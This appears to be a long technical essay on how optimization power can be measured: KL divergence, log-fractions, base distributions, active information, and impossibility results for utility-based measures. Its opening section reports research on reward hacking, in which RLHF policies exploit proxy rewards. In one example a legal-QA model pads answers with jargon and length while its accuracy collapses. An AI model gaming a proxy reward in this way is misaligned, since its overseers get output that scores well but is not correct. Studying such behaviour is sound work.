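Later experiments have repeatedly found the rise and fall reported in 2022, but they give no reason to expect it at the same KL in different systems. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran the closest retest in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They propose that the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, whichever is smaller.

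The logarithm arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different replies, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others. Even perfect use of the data can therefore do no better than pick the best of 2*M* replies. If quality is normally distributed, that reply is about √(2 · ln(2*M*)) standard deviations above the mean. With 300,000 comparisons, KL beyond about 13 nats can't raise this limit, and ten times as much data would add only 2.3 nats to the useful amount of KL. That amount is smaller if only some of the replies are relevant to a given prompt.

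The highest gold score over all values of *n* up to 8,192 closely followed the square root of log *M* as the data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, but log *M* alone explained 99.0%, so these data hardly distinguish the two. Both fitted much better than growth in proportion to *M* or its square root. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-*n* and exponential reweighting of existing samples, and they left training a policy by reinforcement learning to future work.

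Trained policies with similar KL have had very different outcomes. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies a form of reinforcement learning that rewards varied output instead of penalizing distance from the base policy. With Pythia models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, the KL grew steadily without an immediate collapse. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, similar KL values coincided with severe overoptimization. In an earlier result from 2022, two policies of different sizes peaked at nearly the same KL. The newer study's method was also very sensitive to training step size, which could explain why the middle-sized model did worst.

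The KL can also be higher in the run that fails. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) compares three versions of a reinforcement-learning method meant to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In the first version, the reward rose briefly and then collapsed, while the KL climbed and the replies shrank to almost nothing. A minimum reply length stabilized the second version, and the third had the steadiest growth in reward. The KL was close to zero in both. These are training rewards, which are weaker evidence of true performance than a separate gold score.

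In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on yes-or-no legal questions with a proxy reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy reward climbed steadily while accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. This drop doesn't clearly show that the model became worse at law, because its replies grew until they filled the 256-token limit, which usually cut them off before the final answer line. The share of replies with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%.

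The size of that failure depends on the definition of success, so the same policy, with the same KL, can count as collapsed or barely changed. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a score that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the published percentages, this score fell only from about 0.10 to 0.035, because the model had lost nearly as many wrong answers as right ones.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the same rise and fall in creative writing. They used online direct preference optimization, which updates a policy using an evaluator's choices between pairs of the policy's newly generated replies. A separate 32-billion-parameter gold model compared the resulting stories, and they converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. One policy, whose evaluator agreed with the gold model on 83.2% of test pairs,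 rose to a rating of 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. Another policy was trained with an untrained version of the same evaluator, which agreed with the gold model on only 60.0% of pairs. This policy had a lower peak but was rated 542 at step 460. The paper reports ratings by training step, so the results confirm the shape of the 2022 curves but don't test how those curves depend on KL.

Training the evaluator on fresh data can delay the fall in gold score. Gao and colleagues had predicted that splitting a given distance *d* into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by β · *d* · ln *k*, so each further round would add less than the one before. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold model and found that overoptimization shrank but didn't disappear, with improvements levelling off after three rounds.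 Restarting from the base policy each round was the most robust approach. The prediction assumes that the distances of successive rounds add up, which they don't when every round restarts from the base policy.

KL may predict how much ability a model loses better than how much it gains. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL from the original model, measured on the new task, determined how much a model forgot of its earlier abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. Across its models, training methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and the drop in performance on other tasks was 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation.

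## How much depends on the choice of base distribution?

Experiments with language models usually use a model the developers already have as the base distribution. In most other settings, someone has to choose the base distribution, and that choice can affect the number of bits more than the search does.

Suppose a search succeeds only if it produces one particular English sentence of 100 characters. Its log-fraction is then minus the logarithm of that sentence's base probability. If each character is equally likely to be any of the 26 letters or a space, it contributes log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits, for a total of about 475 bits.

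Someone who knows English can predict much of a sentence before reading it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how much in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He asked a person to guess texts one letter at a time and counted the guesses that each letter took. When the person had already seen about 100 letters, the first guess was right 80% of the time. From these counts Shannon estimated that each further character carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits on average. At that rate, 100 characters are worth only 60 to 130 bits. He also calculated figures for simpler models of English:

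| Base distribution | Bits per character | Bits for 100 characters |
|---|---|---|
| All letters and the space equally likely | 4.76 | 475 |
| Each character as frequent as in English | 4.03 | 403 |
| Each character predicted from the one before | 3.32 | 333 |
| Each character predicted from the two before | 3.1 | 311 |
| A person's predictions from about 100 characters | 0.6–1.3 | 60–130 |

The bottom row applies to a sentence in the middle of a text. The opening is harder to guess. Shannon's bounds for the first 15 characters total 23 to 37 bits, compared with 9 to 20 bits for 15 characters later in the text. Estimates from gambling, data compression and string matching are somewhat higher, ranging from 1.25 to 1.77 bits per character in *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009).

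Even "a good model of English" doesn't specify a single base distribution. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated Shannon's guessing game with four language models in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. On web text, the models' average bits per character were within Shannon's bounds with 100 characters of context, but kept decreasing as the context grew to about 10,000 characters. The same sentence therefore tends to score fewer bits late in a long document than near its beginning. Poems scored higher than web text or encyclopedia articles.

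A more realistic base lowers some scores and raises others, because probabilities add up to 1 and making some texts likelier makes others less likely. Suppose the task is to write 100 characters without the letter E. If all characters are equally likely, this happens by chance 2.3% of the time and is worth 5.4 bits. Shannon puts the frequency of E at 10.7%, which raises the score to 16.3 bits.

### The usual choices

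A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines a robot that tidies a room. The commenter gives the room a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot, so tidying it counts as 11 bits of optimization. The next table adds other possible base distributions, with invented probabilities.

| Base distribution | Chance of a tidy room | Bits | What the bits measure |
|---|---|---|---|
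| Uniform over the ways to put ten objects in eight places, one of them tidy | 1 in 2³⁰ | 30 | How small the target is among all outcomes |
| The room without the robot | 1 in 2,048 | 11 | How much difference the robot makes |
| The robot moving at random | 1 in a million | 19.9 | How much its choice of movements adds to having arms and wheels |
| An older tidying robot | 3 in 4 | 0.42 | How much it improves on the existing alternative |
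| The beliefs of an observer who knows the robot is there | 99% | 0.01 | How much the result surprises that observer |

The uniform base depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. If the list contains only "tidy" and "untidy", the 30 bits become 1. The method works best when the outcomes have a natural list, such as the genetic sequences that biologists count for functional information.

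"Without the robot" leaves open what else would change, though it sounds more definite. We get 11 bits by assuming that everyone else carries on as before. But the people who live there might notice that the robot was gone and tidy the room themselves half the time, which would reduce the robot's contribution to 1 bit.

A random policy is a useful base when the difficulty lies in choosing among available actions. Another commenter describes two adjacent buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first is no harder than pressing the second, but it scores an enormous number of bits relative to all possible worlds. It scores only 1 bit relative to a random press. A random policy also has a weakness as a base, since adding six useless buttons raises the score to 3 bits.

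Researchers who work with language models use a base distribution that is already competent. Best-of-64 selection amounts to 4.6 bits of optimization relative to the model that wrote the samples. For 100-character answers, the figure would be several hundred bits relative to random letters and spaces, and nearly all of those bits would come from the model's knowledge of English.

Changing the base can also reverse a comparison between average scores, although a better outcome never scores lower than a worse one. In the earlier example with three equally likely outcomes, an even gamble between the best and worst averaged more bits than always getting the middle one. If the base instead gives the worst outcome a probability of 90% and the other two 5% each, the middle outcome scores 3.32 bits and the gamble averages only 2.16.

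### Solutions that seem obvious

People often use a competent default as the base distribution without noticing. Yudkowsky points out in *Measuring Optimization Power* that a solution that comes to mind without noticeable effort seems probable in advance, so people give little credit for it, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would find it very hard. They measure how improbable a solution is among those that would take them some effort.

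Suppose the base includes only solutions at least as good as the obvious one. If a random attempt is at least as good as the obvious solution with probability 2⁻³⁵, and at least as good as a better solution with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, the better solution is worth 40 bits against random attempts but only 5 bits against the restricted base, a discount of 35 bits. In 2008, Yudkowsky thought this kind of discounting was one reason people said AI had made no progress. They judged programs against what any person could do, and the programs fell short even of that.

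The measure of optimization can change once a solution exists, as it does for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If the base distribution is random legal moves, each game Deep Blue wins adds more bits. Yudkowsky says its programmers can treat Deep Blue as a single effort, because once they have written the program, they expect it to keep winning.

A commenter took this further with checkers, for which researchers have built a program that plays provably correct moves. The commenter suggested that if the program's play is as predictable as water running downhill, then playing checkers requires no optimization. Others objected that someone may still have had to optimize to find the solution. The disagreement largely disappears once each side states its base, because correct play scores many bits relative to random moves and none relative to a program that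 already plays correctly.

### Uniform on which scale?

Whether a distribution over continuous outcomes is uniform depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose the possible failure rates of a manufacturing process run from one in a million to 1, and a search for a low rate finds a process that fails one time in 1,000. If all rates are equally likely, about one process in 1,000 does at least as well, so the result is worth about 10 bits.

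Another engineer might record the same failure rates as powers of ten, with exponents from −6 to 0. The process the search found has an exponent of −3, halfway between them. If all exponents are equally likely, half of all processes do at least as well, so the result is worth 1 bit. The two engineers agree about the process, the ranking and the possible failure rates, and both call their base distribution uniform.

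Changing the scale doesn't change the number of bits if the base changes with it. Suppose *y* = *g*(*x*) is the new scale, where *g* is smooth and gives each *x* its own *y*. Changing from *x* to *y* divides both the new policy's density and the base density by |*g*′(*x*)|. The factor cancels in the ratio *q*/*p*, so the KL divergence stays the same. A filter that accepts only failure rates of one in 1,000 or lower has a KL divergence of 10 bits from the first engineer's base and 1 bit from the second's, whether the graph shows rates or exponents. The log-fraction also stays the same, because the probability *F*(*x*) doesn't depend on the scale.

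Once a base is chosen, KL doesn't depend on units, but the formula doesn't determine which engineer is right. They also can't avoid choosing a base by reporting only how concentrated the results are, because the entropy of a continuous distribution changes with the unit. A length equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 metre has an entropy of 0 bits in metres and 6.6 bits in centimetres.

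### Does the measure describe the system or the observer?

An observer who can predict the tidying robot perfectly gives a tidy room a probability of 1, which makes it worth 0 bits. This is the extreme case of an objection Garrett Baker raised in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, that a system becomes less of an optimizer the better one understands it. If so, the bits describe the observer's ignorance rather than the system. Baker added that an optimization algorithm would stop being one for the programmer who wrote it and knew where it would end up.

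The reply that the surprise is conditional on there being no optimizer holds for the robot, because learning how the robot works doesn't change its score of 11 bits. Better information about the room can even raise the score. If an observer learns that nobody else has a key, the chance of the room being tidied without the robot may fall to one in a million, and the robot's result is then worth almost 20 bits.

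Altair replies that optimization is defined as a system's state moving up an ordering, and that the bits only measure how much of it occurred. Length similarly measures how big an object is without defining what an object is. Another commenter objected that length seems to belong to the object, whereas the bits still depend on someone's probabilities.

The objection is harder to answer if the observer knows everything. The same commenter argued that the world goes only one way, so such an observer has no alternative to compare it with. A defender of the measure answered that we can run a controlled experiment instead of imagining other worlds, by setting up the same messy room with and without the robot and recording what happens.

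The experiment lets two people check the base distribution, but it has limits. If someone recreates the room exactly and it always stays untidy without the robot, the base probability of a tidy room is zero and the robot's score is infinite. A finite score needs some variation between trials, so someone must decide which rooms and households to include. The experiment may also need many trials. To be 95% confident that fewer than one room in 2,048 gets tidied without a robot, an experimenter would have to watch about 6,100 such rooms and see none become tidy.

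Altair hopes to remove the observer by using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that fully describes something. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone believes about it. Altair suggests that a system is objectively being optimized if the complexity of its state is falling, but says that the mathematics is unfinished. One difficulty is that a shorter description needn't be an improvement by anyone's ranking. For example, erasing every book in a library would reduce the library's complexity.

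The commenter who doubted the comparison with length also argued that finding the right default "seems to me to be the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and picking up a bottle is easy if one is within reach. A base that reflects these differences already contains most of what we wanted to know about each task's difficulty. Another commenter replied that every measure needs a base, and that any measure claiming to do without one will turn out to be equivalent to choosing one. Both commenters seem right. The logarithm adds little to a well-chosen base, but stating the base at least shows where two people disagree.

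### Active information

The engineer Robert Marks and the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski built a similar comparison into a measure of search. In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), they compare the probability *q* that a search hits a target with the probability *p* that a baseline search does. They call the logarithm of the ratio *active information*:

active information = log₂(*q*/*p*) = (−log₂ *p*) − (−log₂ *q*)

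The term −log₂ *p* is the difficulty of the problem for the baseline, and −log₂ *q* is the difficulty that remains for the improved search. One of their examples is a lock with five wheels, each numbered 0 to 9. Eight different guesses open it with probability 8 in 100,000, a difficulty of 13.6 bits. Someone who knows that all five digits are even has only 3,125 combinations to try, which leaves 8.6 bits. The difference, 5 bits, is the active information. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) describes this geometrically, as random sampling from a smaller space, in this case one 32 times smaller.

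If a search always succeeds, its active information is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the baseline's probability of success. If the target consists of the best outcomes in a ranking, this equals the log-fraction of the worst outcome in the target. A search that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. Making *Q* random guesses instead of one adds about log₂ *Q* bits, as long as success remains unlikely.

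The choice of base distribution doesn't affect the difference between two searches' scores on a fixed target. Knowing that the first digit of the combination is 7 is worth log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, and knowing that all the digits are even is worth 5 bits, 1.7 more. Changing the base *p* would change both scores by the same amount, so the difference would still be 1.7 bits. People who disagree about the base can still agree on how much better one search is than another at hitting a given target. This isn't true of KL divergence, because the difference between two policies' KLs generally depends on the base.

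The formula comes from arguments for intelligent design, the view that an intelligent designer, not undirected evolution, produced some features of living things. Its statistical ideas go back to Dembski's earlier work. Tellgren (2007), in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, notes that the terms Dembski introduced to the movement are all directly related to logarithms of probabilities. Dembski announced the 2009 paper on a blog as a "Pro-ID" article.

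The paper concludes that it is inappropriate to say that evolutionary algorithms create new information. One program it criticizes, written by the biologist Richard Dawkins, evolves random letters into the 28-character line "Methinks it is like a weasel". According to *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009), random typing would need about 10⁴⁰ tries and one version of the program about 728, which gives 124 bits of active information. The ratio here compares numbers of tries instead of probabilities. Dembski and Marks argue that these bits were in the program from the start, because the program tells the search which letters are already correct.

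That describes the program fairly, because the program contains the target phrase. The wider argument depends on a theorem about how rare good searches are. Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert treat every probability distribution over outcomes as a possible search and draw one uniformly at random. The average chance of hitting the target over all these searches is *p*. If a fraction *f* of them succeed with probability at least *q*, the average must be at least *f* · *q*, so *f* can't exceed *p*/*q*. At most 1 in 2^*b* searches therefore has *b* or more bits of active information. From this they argue that finding such a search requires at least *b* bits of information. Dembski's *Nature's Missing Law of Information* presents a 2025 monograph subtitled *Search Processes Only Redistribute Existing Information*.

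Critics have mostly accepted the theorem but rejected what its defenders infer from it. Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, point out that most of the "searches" being counted ignore fitness, and some prefer less fit organisms. They consider a simple organism with a random DNA sequence of 1,000 bases. In one step, it moves to the fittest of 3,001 sequences: its own and the 3,000 that differ from it by one base. It reaches the fittest possible sequence if it starts there or one change away, so a single step of selection makes it about 3,001 times as likely to get there as a random draw, which is 11.6 bits of active information.

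English also simulated repeated steps when each sequence's fitness is random and independent of its neighbours', which is one of the worst cases for selection. The organism still typically stopped at a sequence fitter than 99.98% of all sequences, a log-fraction of about 12 bits. They argue that real fitness varies more smoothly, because ordinary physics has only weak long-range interactions, and that this makes selection far more effective. High active information can therefore result from reproduction, differences in fitness and physical law, with no designer choosing the search.

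The dispute is again about the base distribution. Dembski and Marks assume a uniform distribution when nothing is known about the problem. They defend this with Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, which gives equal probability to events we have no grounds to distinguish, but they also say that "other baselines can be used". The mathematician Olle Häggström titled his reply to them *Uniform distribution is a model assumption* (2007). In *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2007), he examined the assumptions behind an earlier argument by Dembski and concluded that the argument was irrelevant to evolutionary biology.

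If the base distribution instead describes what reproducing organisms do under the existing laws of physics, ordinary evolution has close to 0 bits of active information. The theorem gives no reason to prefer the uniform base to this one. Felsenstein and English say that why the laws of physics are as they are is a question for cosmologists, not biologists.

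## Can one measure meet every reasonable requirement?

Even when everyone agrees on the base distribution, the log-fraction doesn't account for how much better one outcome is than another, and KL divergence doesn't account for which outcomes are better. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that uses utilities but doesn't depend on their units and isn't too sensitive to odd details such as the value of the worst outcome. Later in 2023 they stated these as formal requirements and found that almost no new measure could meet them.

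The condition about units arises because a utility function describes choices between gambles, and those choices determine it only up to a scale and a zero point. Doubling every utility, or adding 100 to each, changes none of the choices, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

### The requirements

Here *p* is the base distribution, *q* is the distribution of outcomes that a system achieves, *u* is the utility function, and E_*q*[*u*] is the average utility under *q*. The measure is some function *M*(*p*, *q*, *u*).

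| Requirement | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Continuity: small changes in probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly | *M* is continuous in *p*, *q* and *u* |
| Rescaling utility changes nothing | *M*(*p*, *q*, α*u*) = *M*(*p*, *q*, *u*) for every α > 0 |
| Shifting utility changes nothing | *M*(*p*, *q*, *u* + β) = *M*(*p*, *q*, *u*) for every β |
| Unchanged expected utility scores zero | *M*(*p*, *q*, *u*) = 0 whenever E_*q*[*u*] = E_*p*[*u*] |
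| Strict monotonicity: higher expected utility scores higher | *M*(*p*, *q*, *u*) > *M*(*p*, *q*′, *u*) whenever E_*q*[*u*] > E_*q*′[*u*] |
| Linearity: a mixture of two distributions scores the weighted average of their scores | *M*(*p*, λ*q* + (1 − λ)*q*′, *u*) = λ*M*(*p*, *q*, *u*) + (1 − λ)*M*(*p*, *q*′, *u*) for λ from 0 to 1 |

Another informal requirement is that the measure be interesting and not weird. "Interesting" means that it reveals something hard to see from the utilities themselves.

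Linearity holds exactly when the score of a distribution is the average of the scores of single outcomes. The average log-fraction has this property, as does entropy in information theory, which is the average surprise of individual outcomes. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted linearity because of this analogy with entropy.

Strict monotonicity is easier to dispute. Getting away with an armed robbery may be much harder than holding down a menial job and still bring in less money. For someone who wants income, the requirement gives the robbery the lower score. One can defend this by saying that only useful optimization should count, but then the measure no longer reflects how difficult a result was to achieve.

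The continuity requirement needs an exception for someone who is indifferent between all outcomes. If we shrink every utility towards zero, the rescaling requirement keeps the score constant. At the limit, all outcomes are equally good, so the score has to be zero. Without the exception, continuity would make every score zero, and no measure could satisfy strict monotonicity.

### Why only expected utility is left

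Write *s*(*x*) for the score of a system that always produces outcome *x*. By linearity, the score of any *q* is the average of *s* under *q*, so *s* works like a utility function. By strict monotonicity, it ranks all gambles in the same order as *u* does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard result on utility, implies that two utility functions which rank every gamble alike differ only in scale and zero point. So *s*(*x*) = *a* · *u*(*x*) + *b*, with *a* positive. The score has to be zero when *q* equals *p*, which determines *b* and leaves

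*M*(*p*, *q*, *u*) = *a* · (E_*q*[*u*] − E_*p*[*u*])

The factor *a* may depend on *p* and *u*, but not on what the system achieved.

The earlier case of three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4 shows why a logarithm fails here. Always getting the middle outcome has the same expected utility as a gamble with a 3 in 4 chance of the best and a 1 in 4 chance of the worst. The two must have equal scores, because otherwise a tiny change could make the higher-scoring one worse in expected utility while it still scored higher. The middle outcome's score must then lie 75% of the way from worst to best, as its utility does, but the log-fraction puts it at 37%.

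All that remains is to choose *a*. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested two ways, and the table adds the simplest one, dividing by the gap between the best and worst outcomes:

| What the gain in expected utility is divided by | Always the middle outcome | Always the best | Even gamble between worst and best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst utility | 0.17 | 0.42 | −0.08 |
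| Standard deviation of utility under the base | 0.39 | 0.98 | −0.20 |
| Largest possible gain over the base | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.20 |

Of the three, only the standard deviation ignores outcomes that are impossible under the base distribution. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of minus a million would shrink the first row almost to zero, and adding one with a utility of plus a million would do the same to the last row. The standard deviation has a different problem, which is that it is zero when the base distribution makes one outcome certain.

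The same reader thought that anyone who wants a utility-based measure should give up on bits, because utilities can have any distribution and rarity needn't vary smoothly with them.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel consider the theorem a negative result because they had hoped for a measure that would do for utility what Shannon's information did for probability, and every row of the table is just expected utility in different units. They allow that a factor *a* with a subtler dependence on *p* and *u* might still be interesting. The standard deviation is still a useful unit because, if utilities are normally distributed under the base distribution, a gain of *k* standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least *k*²/2 nats, so the score gives the minimum change from the base distribution.

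### Utility as code length

John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, gets bits out of utilities by way of data compression. An efficient code has short descriptions for common things, as Morse code has one symbol for "e" and four for "q". If a model gives outcome *x* a probability of *m*(*x*), the ideal description of *x* is −log₂ *m*(*x*) bits long. Wentworth builds the model from the utility function, which in base 2 gives

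*m*(*x*) = 2^(α · *u*(*x*)) / *Z*

description length of *x* = log₂ *Z* − α · *u*(*x*)

Here α is any positive number and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Raising expected utility is then equivalent to shortening the average description. In Wentworth's example, the code describes a finished house briefly and a pile of lumber at length, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

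For utilities of 0, 3 and 4 with α = 1, the descriptions are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits long. Describing a random draw takes 2.31 bits on average, so always getting the middle outcome saves 0.67 bits, which equals its gain in expected utility. With α = 10 it saves 6.7 bits, although the system and its goal are the same. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the equivalence is correct but doesn't give a useful measure in bits, because the bits are just rescaled utilities.

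A commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and someone who likes three quarters of them, chosen at random. Describing a state they like takes 99.58 bits instead of 100, so satisfying them hardly compresses anything. Wentworth replied that this is how it should be, because such a large target takes little optimization to hit. That is right for the log-fraction, which is 0.42 bits here. But if liked states have a utility of 1 and the rest 0, the code built from those utilities uses α/4 fewer bits for a liked state than it uses on average for a random draw, and α can be anything.

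In some systems α isn't arbitrary. Another commenter suggested that real systems pick better options with higher probability instead of always picking the best, and that the sharpness of their choices would set the scale. A language model trained with a KL penalty comes close to this, because its developers choose the penalty β, which corresponds to 1/α. But for most systems, nobody has said how α would be determined.

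Wentworth also splits the average description length into the entropy of *q* plus KL(*q* ‖ *m*). (A reviewer noticed that the post reverses the KL's arguments.) This KL measures distance to a target, not divergence from a base policy, and if the entropy stays the same, it gets smaller as the search gets better.

### Two other ways to bring in utilities

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to repair the log-fraction by weighting each outcome by its utility above the worst one. If *w* is the utility of the worst outcome,

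bits(*x*) = −log₂ [ Σ_(*y* at least as good as *x*) *p*(*y*) · (*u*(*y*) − *w*) / Σ_(all *y*) *p*(*y*) · (*u*(*y*) − *w*) ]

The formula was meant to give the middle of three outcomes more credit when it is nearly as good as the best, but it doesn't. The worst outcome adds nothing to either sum, so the second-worst always scores 0 bits. With three outcomes, the second-worst is the middle one, so it scores 0 however close it is to the best.

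MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected the formula for a different reason, that one terrible but impossible outcome can distort the score. They say such an outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, but under their own formula it moves the score towards the plain log-fraction. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises the middle outcome's score from 0 to 0.58 bits and the best outcome's from 0.81 to 1.58, almost exactly their plain log-fractions. The objection still holds, since an outcome that can't happen shouldn't affect the score.

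Altair had made an earlier attempt in *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), which treats optimization as something that happens continuously. Its score has the same sign as the change in expected utility, and a constant positive score should mean exponential growth, because Altair thought it natural for optimizers to use their gains to get better at optimizing. The proposal that fits best is

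score at time *t* = (rate of change of expected utility) / |expected utility|

Comparing two distributions instead of two moments gives (E_*q*[*u*] − E_*p*[*u*]) / |E_*p*[*u*]|. For the three outcomes, always getting the middle one scores 0.29. If we add 100 to every utility, which doesn't change the preferences, the score falls to 0.0065.

Altair saw the problem and defended a natural zero, the point at which an optimizer has no resources left and can't do anything. Even with that zero, the formula behaves oddly for negative utilities. A process that starts at a utility of −100 and keeps a constant positive score rises towards zero but never reaches it. One commenter rejected the requirement of exponential growth, arguing that a process needs *increasing* optimization power to grow that fast, and would have used the plain rate of change.

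The later forum post *What is optimization power, formally?* calls Altair's attempt promising but inconclusive. A commenter there proposes using *regret*, the difference between the payoff of the best possible strategy and the payoff of the strategy in use. For average payoffs, this is again expected utility, measured from the optimum instead of from the base.

### The least change that would have done as well

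Scott Garrabrant's proposal gives up linearity. It starts from the least KL divergence needed to do at least as well as the system did. A system that changed the distribution a great deal gets little credit if a much smaller change would have been just as good. When expected utility has gone up, the score is

*M*(*p*, *q*, *u*) = the minimum of KL(*p* ‖ *r*) over every distribution *r* with E_*r*[*u*] ≥ E_*q*[*u*]

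When expected utility has gone down, the score is minus the least KL(*q* ‖ *r*) needed to get back to the base's level.

The definition puts the base distribution first in the KL divergence, the reverse of the usual order in work on language models. As a result, perfect success can have an infinite score while perfect failure has a finite one. Suppose someone prefers heads and forces a fair coin to land heads. No other distribution does as well, so the minimum is KL(fair ‖ heads), which is infinite. With the new distribution first, it would be 1 bit. Forcing the coin to land tails scores −1 bit under the definition as it stands, because KL(tails ‖ fair) is 1 bit.

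Away from the extremes, the definition gives sensible numbers. For utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the distribution that reaches an expected utility of 3 with the lowest KL gives the outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, at a KL of 0.14 bits. A policy that reliably gets the middle outcome therefore scores 0.14 bits. The gamble between the worst and best outcomes scores −0.02 bits, although its average log-fraction is higher. If the new distribution comes first in the KL divergence, the reliable policy scores 0.12 bits. Its own KL is 1.58 bits, so about 1.46 bits of its change were not needed to reach that expected utility.

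But an impossible outcome can distort this measure too. Suppose we add an outcome that is worth a million and has a base probability of zero. If the base distribution comes first in the KL, shifting less than a millionth of the probability onto that outcome is enough to reach an expected utility of 3, so the reliable policy's score falls from 0.14 bits to about a millionth of a bit. Putting the new distribution first prevents this, because giving an impossible outcome any probability then makes the KL infinite. It doesn't help if the outcome is merely very rare. With a base probability of one in a trillion, the score is still only about 0.00001 bits, for the same reason that heavy-tailed scores let a policy reach a high average with almost no KL.

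Giving up linearity also has less benefit than it seems to. Among systems that raise expected utility above the base's level, Garrabrant's score depends on *q* only through its expected utility, so it ranks them exactly as expected utility does. It adds a conversion rate into bits, which depends on how hard the base distribution makes it to raise expected utility. However, single outcomes no longer have scores, so someone who has seen one result can't score it without knowing how often the system gets the others. For example, in the version with the new distribution first, a coin that always lands heads scores 1 bit and a fair coin scores 0, but an even mixture of the two, which lands heads 75% of the time, scores 0.19 instead of the 0.5 that linearity would require.

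Below the base's level, the score also depends on the rest of *q*, and it can violate strict monotonicity, although MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say it satisfies this requirement. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the even gamble between the worst and best outcomes has an expected utility of 2 and scores −0.02 bits. A system that gets the middle outcome 67% of the time and the worst otherwise has a higher expected utility, 2.01, but a lower score, −0.04 bits.

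MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought the most promising next step was a requirement for sequences of events, such as that the scores for independent achievements should add. Garrabrant's measure fails a simple version of this even with the new distribution first. Suppose two independent problems each have normally distributed utility with a standard deviation of 1. A system that gains 2 on the first and nothing on the second scores 2 nats and 0 nats. If we treat them as one problem and add the utilities, the same system scores only 1 nat, because a gain of 1 on each problem would give the same total utility and score 0.5 nats on each.

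### Are rankings enough?

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel doubted whether they were looking for the right thing. Utility may already be the measure of optimization, with nothing further to derive from it. The analogy with information theory might also be only formal, and a definition might be easier to find by starting from a clear practical use than from a list of desirable properties.

They still suspected that Altair might be right to build on rankings alone. In 2012 Altair had considered it a drawback that the log-fraction ignores the size of utilities. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* instead treats this as a deliberate restriction, since a system can move up a ranking whether or not anyone assigns numerical values to the outcomes. On this view, maximizing utility is one kind of optimization with extra structure, and the impossibility result concerns only that structure.

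*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) argues that the extra structure is needed again once results are uncertain. One system gets the best outcome half the time and the third best otherwise. Another gets the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best 1% of the time. A ranking alone isn't enough to determine which optimizes more. That would require one system to be at least as likely as the other to reach each level of the ranking or better, but the first is more likely to get the best outcome and the second is more likely to get at least the second best.

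Log-fractions give an answer, but it depends on the base distribution. With eight equally likely outcomes, the first system averages 2.21 bits and the second 1.99. If the base instead gives the best outcome a probability of 40%, the second best 1% and the third best 49%, the averages are about 0.74 and 1.27. The base then acts as a utility function. The 2024 post raises the same objection to *counterfactual optimization*, a measure from Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* meant for systems that would have moved along the ranking anyway. Choosing the system that scores highest on this measure amounts to maximizing an expected value at some fixed future time.

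This criticism counts against using rankings to compare systems whose results vary, but it doesn't apply to Altair's definition where there is a single known course of events. The 2024 post suggests looking for conditions under which a ranking of states would also rank whole courses of events, without assigning numbers to them.

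## Do the bits show how much searching was done?

A lock has 20 two-way switches, and only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible settings opens it. A thief who can test only complete settings may need about a million tries. If each switch clicks when it is in the right position, the thief can test them one at a time and needs only 20 tests. A random setting has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of opening the lock, so opening it is a 20-bit result in both cases.

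Other locks fall in between. Suppose the switches form groups, and the lock clicks when every switch in a group is right. A group of *k* switches has 2^*k* settings, and the thief needs at most 2^*k* − 1 tests to identify the right one, because if all but one fail, the remaining setting must be right.

| Switches per group | Most tests needed | Result, bits | Bits per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 0.00002 |
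| 10 | 2,046 | 20 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 124 | 20 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

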